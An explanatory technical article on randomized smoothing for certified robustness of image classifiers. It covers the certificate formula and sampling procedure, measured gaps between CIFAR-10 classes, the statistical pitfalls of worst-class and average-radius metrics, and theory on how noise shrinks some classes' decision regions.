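# Class and subgroup disparities in certified robustness under randomized smoothing

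## How a randomized smoothing certificate works

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, into a second classifier whose predictions are provably stable. For each input, the method guarantees that the second classifier's label cannot change as long as the input moves by less than a stated distance. That distance varies from input to input, and it is much shorter for some classes of image and some groups of people than for others. Researchers disagree about which step of the method causes this disparity.

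Given an image that a modern classifier labels correctly, an attacker can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that most early defences worked only until somebody designed a stronger attack. A certified defence avoids this problem by guaranteeing that no perturbation up to a given size will change the predicted label, however the attacker finds it.

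### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The base classifier, written f, is the ordinary network that labels single inputs. The smoothed classifier, written g, adds random Gaussian noise to an input x many times over, runs each noisy copy through f, and returns the label that comes up most often:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε is a separate random number for every coordinate of the input, such as each colour value of each pixel in an image. Its standard deviation σ, called the noise level, is the same for all inputs. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against and can be pictured as drowning them out.

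Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed the idea earlier under the name PixelDP, with a looser guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved the version now in general use. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most frequent label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, measured in L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. An L2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 (the full range) to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, or 8 to each of a thousand. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal draw falls with probability p. It equals 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.33 at p = 0.99, and grows without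 limit as p approaches 1.

Since p_B can never exceed 1 − p_A, one can put that worst value into the formula, which then shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

This is positive only when p_A is above one half.

The proof assumes only that the base classifier gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, then finds the classifier for which a perturbation δ lowers that share the most. Perturbing x by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Using the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistical hypothesis testing, Cohen and colleagues show that the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary between A and everything else, perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability of A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. A remains the majority label while this probability is above one half, which holds when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25,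 a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the probability to about 0.91 at worst, and one of length 0.5 to about 0.63. The guarantee ends at a length of about 0.58, where the probability reaches one half.

That last figure is the certified radius for p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25. At the same noise level, an input with p_A = 0.70 gets a radius of about 0.13, and one with p_A = 0.55 gets about 0.03. The smoothed classifier may label all three correctly. If the base classifier mistakes a certain kind of cat picture for a dog in three out of ten noisy copies, the smoothed classifier still labels it "cat", but the radius is less than a quarter of the radius at p_A = 0.99. A class that the base classifier often confuses with another under noise will therefore have small radii even where its labels are correct.

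The radius is also far from linear in p_A. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius by about 0.7σ, as much as raising it from 0.5 or lower to 0.76. Small differences in p_A among very easy inputs therefore produce large differences in radius.

The short formula can certify a smaller radius than the full one. If an input has p_A = 0.55 and the remaining 45% of its noisy copies scatter over many labels, none above 10%, then at σ = 0.25 the full formula would certify a radius of about 0.18, while the short one certifies 0.03. Cohen and colleagues accepted this loss because they observed that the remaining copies typically go almost entirely to one runner-up.

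The full formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because for any perturbation longer than R there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed label changes. For a particular network, the true safe distance may be longer. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, R is exactly the distance from the input to the boundary. But Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, yet whose certified radius at one chosen input is arbitrarily close to zero. The gap in certified radius between two classes may therefore differ from the gap in how hard they are to attack.

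### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, takes an input, a noise level and an accepted failure rate α, and runs as follows.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), label them with the base classifier, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the top label.
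2. Draw a much larger fresh set (100,000) and count how many get the guessed label.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, a number that lies below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α. They set α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means returning neither a label nor a radius.

Steps 1 and 2 use separate samples because picking the winning label and measuring its share on the same draws would bias the share upward. A wrong guess in step 1 does not invalidate the guarantee. The guessed label will then usually fall short of one half in step 3, and the procedure will abstain.

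The bound in step 3 is normally the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives it as Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1), the α-quantile of a beta distribution, where k is the count for the guessed label and n is the number of copies. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57 instead of 0.58. With 70,000 in agreement, the radius also shrinks by less than 0.01. When the proportion is near one half, the bound can determine whether the input is certified. With 50,400 copies in agreement, it is just under 0.5, so the procedure abstains. The procedure also abstains when the correct label leads with 45% against several weaker rivals, although the smoothed classifier is right on that input.

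Finite sampling also limits the radius. Even if the true p_A is 1 and all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A cannot exceed α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for α = 0.001 and n = 100,000. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives a maximum radius of roughly 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. More sampling helps little, since a million copies would raise the maximum only to about 4.3σ. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the base classifier's task harder.

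Certification is slow. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. They needed 110 seconds for each image in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, so they certified only 500 of its images. That averages half an image per class, which is too few to compare classes. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate that certifying the full set of 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours on one card. They train a second network to predict, directly from the clean image, the share of noisy copies that would get each label, and reach certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method. A single correction, fitted on held-out data, makes the predicted shares conservative. The guarantee holds with high probability for an input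 drawn at random from the whole test distribution, so it could fail more often in one class than in another.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that the original certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of label but does not show whether the label is correct. Their example is a classifier that returns one fixed label with probability 0.75 for every input. Every input then receives a certificate, most of them for a wrong label. The guarantee also covers only the kind of change it measures, so a rotated or shifted image can easily lie outside an L2 radius.

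### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the base classifier labels noisy copies of the input correctly. A network trained only on clean images does this badly. In high dimensions, a Gaussian puts almost none of its probability near its centre, so at moderate noise levels the distribution of noisy images hardly overlaps with that of natural images.

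Noise training, also called Gaussian data augmentation, is the standard remedy. At each training step, the developer adds fresh Gaussian noise to the images and trains the network to predict the original labels. Cohen and colleagues also justify this mathematically. The goal is to raise the log-probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy correctly. The usual cross-entropy loss, computed on noisy images, bounds an approximation of this log-probability, so minimising the loss pushes the log-probability up.

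They normally train and predict with the same noise level. When they held the prediction noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise, certified accuracy fell if the training noise was lower or higher than 0.50, and too little seemed to hurt more than too much.

Smoothing can in principle be added to any trained model, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* observes that relying on noise training increases the computation needed for training, lowers accuracy on clean images and prevents off-the-shelf networks from being certified directly. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that noise training can also favour some classes over others.

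### Measures of accuracy and radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Inputs on which the procedure abstains count as failures. At r = 0, certified accuracy is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier. Published figures are approximate because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but Cohen and colleagues computed a rigorous lower bound for one ImageNet model and found the difference negligible.

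Their results on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, in per cent, show both the trade-off that σ controls and the ceiling on the radius:

| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The rows for σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25 contain zeros because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is about 0.46 and 0.95 respectively. Raising σ allows larger radii but makes the classifier mislabel many more inputs.

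Class-wise certified accuracy is certified accuracy computed only on the test inputs of one class, and it varies widely between classes. Worst-class certified accuracy is the lowest of these values. The worst class can change with the radius and the noise level, so two worst-class figures for the same model may refer to different classes.

Such figures rest on small samples. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, certify 50 test images from each CIFAR-10 class, so one image changes a class's score by two percentage points. The lowest of ten uncertain estimates is also, on average, somewhat below the true lowest value. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Jin and colleagues pick the class on which the base model does worst and certify 50 images from that class alone. This saves a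 lot of computation, but another class may do worse after smoothing, or after a method meant to help the chosen class is applied.

Average certified radius is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrongly labelled inputs counted as zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) adopted it in *MACER* because certified accuracy depends on the radius r, which makes two models hard to rank when one is better at small radii and the other at large ones. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it reduces a row of the table to one number.

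The mean certified radius depends heavily on whether misclassified inputs count as zero. Mohapatra and colleagues computed it both ways on CIFAR-10 for noise levels from σ = 0.12 to 3.00. Over correctly classified inputs alone, it rises steadily from 0.34 to 1.80. Over all inputs, it rises from 0.28 to 0.51 at σ = 0.50 and then falls to 0.32, because heavier noise causes more misclassified inputs, which then count as zero.

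## Measured gaps between classes and why averages hide them

Mohapatra and colleagues also measured how often the smoothed classifier labels each CIFAR-10 class correctly. At each of seven noise levels, they trained a base classifier on noisy images, smoothed it with the same amount of noise, and recorded the lowest and highest of the ten class accuracies. The table lists these accuracies, in per cent, beside the mean certified radii.

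| Noise level σ | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy | Gap in points | Mean radius, correctly labelled inputs | Mean radius, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 25.6 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 33.8 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 39.5 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 51.4 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 47.8 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
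| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In these class accuracies, an image counts as correct when the smoothed classifier labels it correctly, even if its certified radius is close to zero. Both columns of radii pool all ten classes, so they do not show how much smaller the radius is for a typical cat image than for a typical ship image.

"Cat" has the lowest accuracy at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00, while the best class changes from "automobile" to "ship". Between the two noise levels, accuracy on "cat" falls by 47 points and the highest class accuracy falls by 21.

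Beyond σ = 1.00 the accuracy gap in percentage points narrows, because the worst class has little accuracy left to lose while the best class keeps losing. The ratio of best-class to worst-class accuracy keeps growing, from 1.4 at σ = 0.12 to 3.5 at σ = 1.00 and 34 at σ = 3.00. Comparing error rates gives the opposite trend, since the worst class makes 4.9 times as many errors as the best at σ = 0.12 but only 1.7 times as many at σ = 3.00. Accuracy is the better basis because a certificate is useful only if the label is correct. Measured by accuracy, the gap widens up to σ = 1.00, the highest level that Cohen and colleagues tabulated for CIFAR-10.

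Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the overall accuracy, because wrongly labelled inputs count as zero in the last column. Accuracy is about 82% at σ = 0.12, 47% at σ = 1.00 and 18% at σ = 3.00. The mean radius of 1.80 at σ = 3.00 covers only the correctly labelled images, of which nearly a quarter come from the best class and fewer than one in a hundred from the worst.

### Which classes fall behind

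Other researchers have found that much the same classes do worst. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) mainly studies adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack algorithm has perturbed to fool it. An appendix also reports the error of each class under randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, against perturbations of L2 length up to 0.5. "Cat" and "dog" had high error both with and without perturbations, and "car" and "ship" had low error. These results appear only in a chart, so they are better evidence for the order of the classes than for the size of the gap.

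The same order appears in an unsmoothed network trained on clean images. Xu and colleagues measured error rates of 11.3% for "cat" and 10.0% for "dog", against 1.8% for "car" and 3.5% for "ship". These gaps are under ten points, far smaller than those in the table above.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski come closer to a measurement of radii by class. They took the network that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noise at σ = 0.50 and counted, for each CIFAR-10 class, the share of test images that received a certificate at two fixed radii. They did not use the full sampling procedure for this count. They used a proxy, a cheap test that approves or rejects an image on the strength of a single noisy copy. The shares, in per cent, are:

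| Class | Approved at r = 0.12 | Approved at r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| automobile | 67.7 | 54.7 |
| ship | 66.0 | 51.5 |
| truck | 62.1 | 48.2 |
| airplane | 59.9 | 44.9 |
| horse | 55.9 | 43.1 |
| frog | 43.2 | 27.3 |
| dog | 35.0 | 18.4 |
| bird | 32.3 | 16.7 |
| deer | 25.4 | 11.1 |
| cat | 23.0 | 7.9 |
| all classes | 47.0 | 32.4 |

All four vehicle classes have higher certified accuracy than any of the six animal classes at both radii. When the required radius rises from 0.12 to 0.25, "cat" loses about two thirds of its certified images and "automobile" loses a fifth. Most certified cats therefore have a radius below 0.25, so the classes differ in the size of the guarantee as well as in how often the label is correct.

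These shares are not class-wise certified accuracy, because an image counts as approved even if its predicted label is wrong. The proxy is also stricter than the full certificate, which approves 71.1% of all images at r = 0.12 and 61.1% at r = 0.25. Because the proxy thresholds the base classifier's confidence, it may reject more images from classes where that confidence is low, and may therefore exaggerate the gap that full certification would show.

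### How much of a gap could be chance

Certification is slow, so evaluators often certify a small sample, and each class's result is based on very few images. Suppose a smoothed classifier gets 21 of 50 images of a class right, or 42%. The standard error is 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 56%. With 1,000 images and the same accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the interval runs from 39% to 45%.

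Comparing two models is even harder. If each scores around 42% on its own sample of 50 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so one model would need to lead by nearly 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Certifying the same images with both models reduces this error, because an unusually hard sample then lowers both scores.

The lowest of several class accuracies can be biased downward by just as much. If ten classes all have a true accuracy of 42% and each is measured on 50 images, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 31% on average and the highest about 53%, purely by chance. An evaluator would report a gap of more than 20 points where none exists. With 1,000 images per class, the apparent gap would be about 5 points.

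The bias grows with the number of classes. For 200 equal classes with 50 images each, the lowest score would average about 23%. The bias shrinks when one class is truly far below the others, because that class will come last in almost any sample. An evaluator can remove the bias by using half of the images to find the worst class and the other half to measure it.

This arithmetic can test the gaps that Mohapatra and colleagues reported. At σ = 1.00, overall accuracy is about 47%. Even if they had certified only 50 images per class, chance would produce a gap of about 22 points among ten equally accurate classes, and the measured gap is 52. At σ = 0.12, the expected gap is 17 points and the measured gap is 26, which is much weaker evidence on its own. "Cat" repeatedly ranks last, which strengthens the evidence because chance would put different classes last in different experiments. Zargarbashi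 and colleagues had about 950 test images per class, so their 45-point gap between "automobile" and "cat" is far outside sampling error.

Cohen and colleagues certified all 1,000 test images of each CIFAR-10 class. At their speed, this takes about 42 hours per noise level, while certifying 500 images in total takes about two hours. Many later evaluations have used only 500. For example, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), which compares standard smoothing with a version that stays valid under floating-point rounding, uses 500 CIFAR-10 images. That is enough to estimate overall certified accuracy to within a few points, but it leaves only about 50 images per class, the same number per class that Jin and colleagues used.

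Even samples larger than the usual 500 ImageNet images are too small to measure each class's certified accuracy reliably. Zargarbashi and colleagues test 2,048 images, or about two per class. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would still give only 50 per class. At that sample size, if all 1,000 classes had a true accuracy of 42%, the lowest measured score would be about 19% by chance alone.

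### What the overall figure leaves out

Suppose two models each certify 60% of a ten-class test set at radius 0.5, with equally many images in every class. Model A certifies 60% of the images in each class. Model B certifies 92%, 90%, 86%, 78%, 70%, 62%, 50%, 38%, 22% and 12% across the ten classes. The models have the same overall certified accuracy, but model B certifies a fifth as many images in its worst class as model A does in that class.

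Average certified accuracy can also rise while accuracy on the worst class falls to zero. If a new version of model B gains 2 points in each of the nine stronger classes and drops from 12% to 0% in the weakest, its overall certified accuracy rises from 60% to 60.6%.

If K classes are the same size and the average certified accuracy is a per cent, the worst class must score at least 100 − K(100 − a) per cent, because at worst it contains all the failures. With ten classes, an average of 95% guarantees at least 50% in the worst class. An average of 90% with ten classes, or even 99.9% with 1,000 classes, guarantees nothing. The highest average for the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues is 83%, so the average alone never rules out a class with no certified images.

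The results of Mohapatra and colleagues include real cases of this kind. The average certified radius is 0.51 at σ = 0.50 and 0.50 at σ = 1.00, a difference smaller than the measurement error, while the accuracy of the worst class drops from 42.4% to 20.8%. The comparison between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.50 is more extreme. The average certified radius is 0.42 at σ = 0.25 and 0.44 at σ = 1.50, so choosing the higher average would reduce the worst class's accuracy from 55.4% to 9.8%.

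There are still good reasons to report an average. Overall certified accuracy estimates the chance that the next image, drawn at random from the same source as the test set, will get the right label and a certified radius of at least r. An operator who receives images in those proportions, and for whom every failure is equally harmful, should choose the model with the higher average, whichever classes its gains come from. The average is also much more precise. On 500 images its standard error is about 2 points, while a worst-class figure from the same images has a standard error of about 7 points and is biased downward. The worst-class figure can also mislead when used alone, because it ranks a model that certifies 30% of every class above one that certifies 28% of one class and 80% of the other nine.

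Average certified accuracy is a fair summary of robustness only if images arrive at random, but certificates are meant to protect against attackers, who can choose which class to attack. Xu and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but is inaccurate and easy to fool on a few signs. An attacker who knows which signs those are can target only them, so a car with this recogniser is less safe than the average suggests. The average also depends on the proportion of images in each class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but a deployed system may receive mostly images of cats. Averages can hide failures for small groups of people in the same way. If a group makes up 2% of a test set, losing all its certificates lowers the average by at most 2 percentage points.

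### Easy inputs, hard inputs and the average radius

Average certified radius, unlike overall certified accuracy, lets one input with a very large radius make up for several with none. Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that returns the same label for every input can reach any average certified radius, given enough noisy copies of each input. Every noisy copy gets that label, so only the number of copies limits the radius. All the certificates then belong to one class.

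Average certified radius can favor a classifier that gets an entire class wrong. In an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1, a constant classifier gives every input the same label, while a second classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly. Most people would call the second more robust. With 50 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies it falls slightly behind, at 0.750 against 0.756. With 200 copies it leads again, at 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead as the number of copies grows. At the standard 100,000 copies, it would score about 1.9 against about 1.3.

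On CIFAR-10, a classifier that called every image a ship would have a larger average certified radius than the trained networks of Mohapatra and colleagues at σ = 1.50 and σ = 3.00. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, its radius would be 3.8σ on the tenth of the test set that shows ships and zero on the rest. Its average would be 0.38 at σ = 1.00, 0.57 at σ = 1.50 and 1.14 at σ = 3.00, while the trained networks scored 0.50, 0.44 and 0.32.

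Sun and colleagues found that the average certified radius also biases real training methods toward easy inputs. The radius formula is so steep near p_A = 1 that a small gain at the largest certifiable p_A adds more than 1,000 times as much radius as the same gain at p_A = 0.5, and a gain below one half adds nothing. On CIFAR-10, between 20% and 50% of images stay below one half after training. Sun and colleagues call these inputs hard and the rest easy. A developer trying to raise the average certified radius has little reason to work on the hard ones.

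In one comparison, five later training methods designed for smoothed classifiers all had a higher average certified radius than plain noise training and a lower accuracy at r = 0, at each of three noise levels. At σ = 1.00, the strongest of them, CAT-RS, raised the average certified radius from 0.534 to 0.815 and certified accuracy at r = 1.0 from 23.8% to 31.0%, but its accuracy at r = 0 fell from 51.5% to 43.2%. The later methods produce more large radii, which is progress for anyone who needs them, but they label fewer images correctly.

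Sun and colleagues then tried to reproduce the gains by deliberately neglecting hard inputs. After a warm-up period, they discarded every training image whose p_A was below a threshold. They trained more often on the remaining images with larger estimated radii, and searched for noise that still made the network misclassify the easy ones. At σ = 1.00 this reached an average certified radius of 0.844, above all five earlier methods, with an accuracy of 42.0% at r = 0. Discarding the hard images alone raised the average certified radius from 0.534 to 0.665, while accuracy at r = 0 fell by nearly 5 points. At σ = 0.25 the same step raised the average radius slightly and barely lowered accuracy, so the accuracy lost by ignoring hard inputs depends on the noise level.

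The experiment groups inputs by difficulty but not by class. If the hard inputs were spread evenly over the classes, neglecting them would not widen the gap between classes. The figures from Mohapatra and colleagues and from Zargarbashi and colleagues make an even spread very unlikely, because a class such as "cat" has far more images that the classifier gets wrong or cannot certify. Training for a high average certified radius therefore probably widens the class gap, although Sun and colleagues did not set out to measure this. They warn that a face recognition model could score well without ever learning some difficult faces, and they recommend publishing the whole distribution of p_A over the test set. That would show how many hard inputs a model fails to learn, but an evaluator would need a separate distribution for each class to see which classes those inputs belong to.

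### Guarantees that hold only on average

In the method of Cohen and colleagues, each input's certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, whatever the input's class. A cat may get a smaller radius than a ship, but both radii are equally reliable. The proxy of Zargarbashi and colleagues and the trained predictor of Park and colleagues are faster but don't provide this guarantee.

Zargarbashi and colleagues set up the proxy by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. They then choose the lowest threshold for the base classifier's confidence at which the proxy rarely approves an image that the full certificate did not certify. For a new image, the proxy adds noise once and approves the image if the base classifier's confidence is above the threshold. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an input although a perturbation within the radius has changed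 its label. The guarantee limits the rate of false approvals, averaged over future inputs, to at most 5%. They state that the guarantee is "not conditional on any particular input, class, or subpopulation".

Calibration on clean images uses a stricter limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), so that the 5% limit holds under attack. At σ = 0.50, the stricter limit is 2.97% for r = 0.12 and 1.60% for r = 0.25. The measured rates over all CIFAR-10 classes were 2.80% and 1.58%, within the stricter limits, but four of the ten classes exceeded the limit at each radius. The "truck" class had the highest rates, 3.46% and 2.63%. Applying the formula in reverse to those two rates gives limits under attack of about 5.7% and 7.5% for trucks, compared with the 5% that holds on average.

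Trucks have a high rate partly because the proxy approves so many of them. The order of the classes is quite different among approved images only. At r = 0.12, the full certificate would have refused 12.0% of approved cats and 12.4% of approved deer, compared with 3.8% of approved ships. Cats get the fewest approvals, and an approval is about three times as likely to be unfounded for a cat as for a ship.

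On ImageNet at r = 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found a false approval rate of zero for the 100 classes with the lowest rates and 4.28% for the 100 with the highest. Sampling error probably accounts for part of this difference, since with about two test images per class, many classes would have no false approvals by chance.

One proposal is to choose a separate threshold for each class, which would need more calibration images. At σ = 0.50 and r = 0.25, the method needs at least 62 calibration images before it can approve anything, and at r = 0.50 it needs 244. With ten classes, these minimums would rise to 620 and 2,440. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 62,000 images even at the smaller radius, more than the 50,000 in its validation set.

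## The view that averaging over noise shrinks some classes

The smoothing step itself could cause the gaps between classes. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the majority vote over noisy copies shrinks the decision regions of some classes and enlarges those of others, even when the base classifier performs well on every class and was never trained on noise. They support this with a geometric argument, proofs for two kinds of decision region, and an experiment on networks trained only on clean images.

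### How the vote moves a boundary

The vote counts only the label of each noisy copy, not the base classifier's confidence, so two base classifiers with the same decision regions produce identical smoothed classifiers. The noisy copies of an input x form a round cloud centred on x, and the smoothed label is the class whose decision region contains the largest share of that cloud.

Smoothing leaves a flat boundary between two classes in place, because an input on the boundary has half of its noise cloud on each side and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing does not change a two-class linear classifier.

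Suppose instead that one class occupies a disc and the other surrounds it. Take an input on the edge of the disc and draw the tangent line there. Half of the noise cloud lies beyond the line and so outside the disc. Part of the other half also falls outside, because the edge curves away from the line. The disc's class therefore gets less than half of the vote, and the smoothed classifier assigns the input to the surrounding class. The boundary moves inward, and more noise moves it further. With two classes, the same argument works in any number of dimensions for every convex region (one without dents or holes) except a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

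The classes cannot all have bounded regions, since together the regions fill an unbounded space. Any space the bounded classes lose goes to classes with unbounded regions. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) illustrate this with a small network trained on two-dimensional points from two classes, one of which occupied a narrow wedge. As they smoothed the network with increasing noise, the wedge shrank noticeably from σ = 1 onward and had almost disappeared at σ = 4. They add that in a bounded input space, extreme noise makes the smoothed classifier predict the class with the largest volume everywhere.

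Images have far more dimensions than this example, so noise moves them much further. The length of the noise is close to σ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so at σ = 0.25 almost every noisy copy lies about 13.9 from the original. The largest radius that the standard procedure can certify at that noise level is 0.95. The smoothed label therefore depends on the base classifier's labels at points much further away than any perturbation the certificate covers.

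### A ball-shaped region

Mohapatra and colleagues work out an exact case. Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier gives the label "class 1" to every input within distance R of the origin and "class 2" to everything else. A noisy copy of the origin stays in the ball if the noise ε is no longer than R. Dividing the squared length of the noise by σ² gives a sum of d squared standard normal draws, which follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, written χ²_d. The share of copies that stay inside is therefore

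p = P(χ²_d ≤ R²/σ²)

The origin has the highest share of any input, because moving the cloud off-centre pushes more of it out of the ball. Once p falls below one half at the origin, the smoothed classifier labels no input "class 1" and the region vanishes. This happens when R²/σ² equals the median of χ²_d, so the vanishing noise level is

σ = R / √(median of χ²_d)

For a ball of radius 1 this gives:

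| Dimensions d | Median of χ²_d | Vanishing noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.37 | 0.650 |
| 30 | 29.3 | 0.185 |
| 50 | 49.3 | 0.142 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 3,071.3 | 0.018 |

Mohapatra and colleagues report 0.651, 0.184 and 0.141 for the first three cases. The median is close to d when d is large, so a ball of radius R vanishes at a noise level of roughly R/√d. In CIFAR-10's input space, a ball would need a radius of about 13.9 to avoid vanishing at σ = 0.25.

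A region can lose its certificates well before it vanishes. The certified radius at the origin is σΦ⁻¹(p), up to the ceiling of 3.8σ that comes from using 100,000 noisy copies. For a ball of radius 1 in three dimensions:

| Noise level σ | Share of copies inside | Radius from the exact share | Ceiling from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | above 0.9999 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
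| 0.3 | 0.989 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.32 | 1.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.573 | 0.11 | 2.29 |

The procedure can certify at most about the smaller of the last two columns. This limit rises from 0.38 at σ = 0.1 to a peak of about 0.81 near σ = 0.21, then falls to 0.11 at σ = 0.6 and reaches zero at σ = 0.65. The rise occurs because the procedure estimates probabilities from a limited sample. With exact probabilities, the radius would start near the true distance of 1, because the edge of the ball is almost flat at the scale of a very small noise cloud, and would only decrease as σ grows. Súkeník and colleagues show the same sampling effect for an input at distance 1 from a flat boundary, where the certified radius falls toward zero at small σ although the true radius stays at 1.

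The peak is lower in higher dimensions. For a ball of radius 1, it is about 0.81 at d = 3 and just under 0.4 at d = 50. Mohapatra and colleagues use this rise and fall to explain why the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 peaks at a noise level between 0.50 and 1.00. That peak is weak evidence for shrinking, since the average would also peak if heavy noise simply made the images harder to recognise.

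### Theorems on bounded and cone-shaped regions

The result for a ball extends to any bounded region, because enlarging a region can only enlarge its smoothed version. A region that fits inside a ball therefore vanishes no later than the ball does. With c classes, Mohapatra and colleagues count an input as still belonging to class 1 while that class holds at least 1/c of the cloud, the smallest share that could win a vote among c classes. This is generous to class 1, so any loss they prove is a minimum. If the smallest ball around the region has radius R, they prove that:

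- the region fits inside a smaller ball after smoothing when σ > R√c/√(2(d − 1)), for three or more dimensions;
- the region has vanished when σ > R√c/√d.

The vanishing bound is loose. For ten classes and 3,072 dimensions, it gives a threshold of σ = 0.057R. By exact calculation, the share of noise around a ball's centre that stays inside the ball falls below one half at σ = 0.0180R and below one tenth at 0.0183R. The region therefore vanishes at about a third of the noise level in the theorem, and the number of classes hardly matters in high dimensions.

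The gap between one half and 1/c matters more for real networks, because the standard procedure abstains when the leading class has less than half of the noisy copies. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, Súkeník and colleagues report that the abstention rate rises from 3.8% at σ = 0.12 to 29.0% at σ = 1.00, while the rate of wrong labels rises from 14.8% to 23.8%. Much of the lost accuracy therefore comes from inputs where no class has a clear majority, rather than from inputs that the classifier assigns to a larger class.

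Mohapatra and colleagues also cover regions that are unbounded but lie inside a half-space, such as a wedge. They enclose the region in a cone with half-angle θ, the angle between the cone's axis and its side, and measure how far the region extends toward the tip. Enough noise makes the region retreat from the tip if

tan θ < √((d − 1) / (2c log(c − 1)))

The right-hand side is large for image data, so even very wide cones meet the condition. The limit on θ is 76.7° for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), 83.2° for CIFAR-10 and 75.2° for ImageNet. A cone with θ = 90° is a half-space. With two classes, the logarithm is zero and the limit disappears, so every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks. They conclude that, among two-class regions that lie inside a half-space, only the half-space does not shrink.

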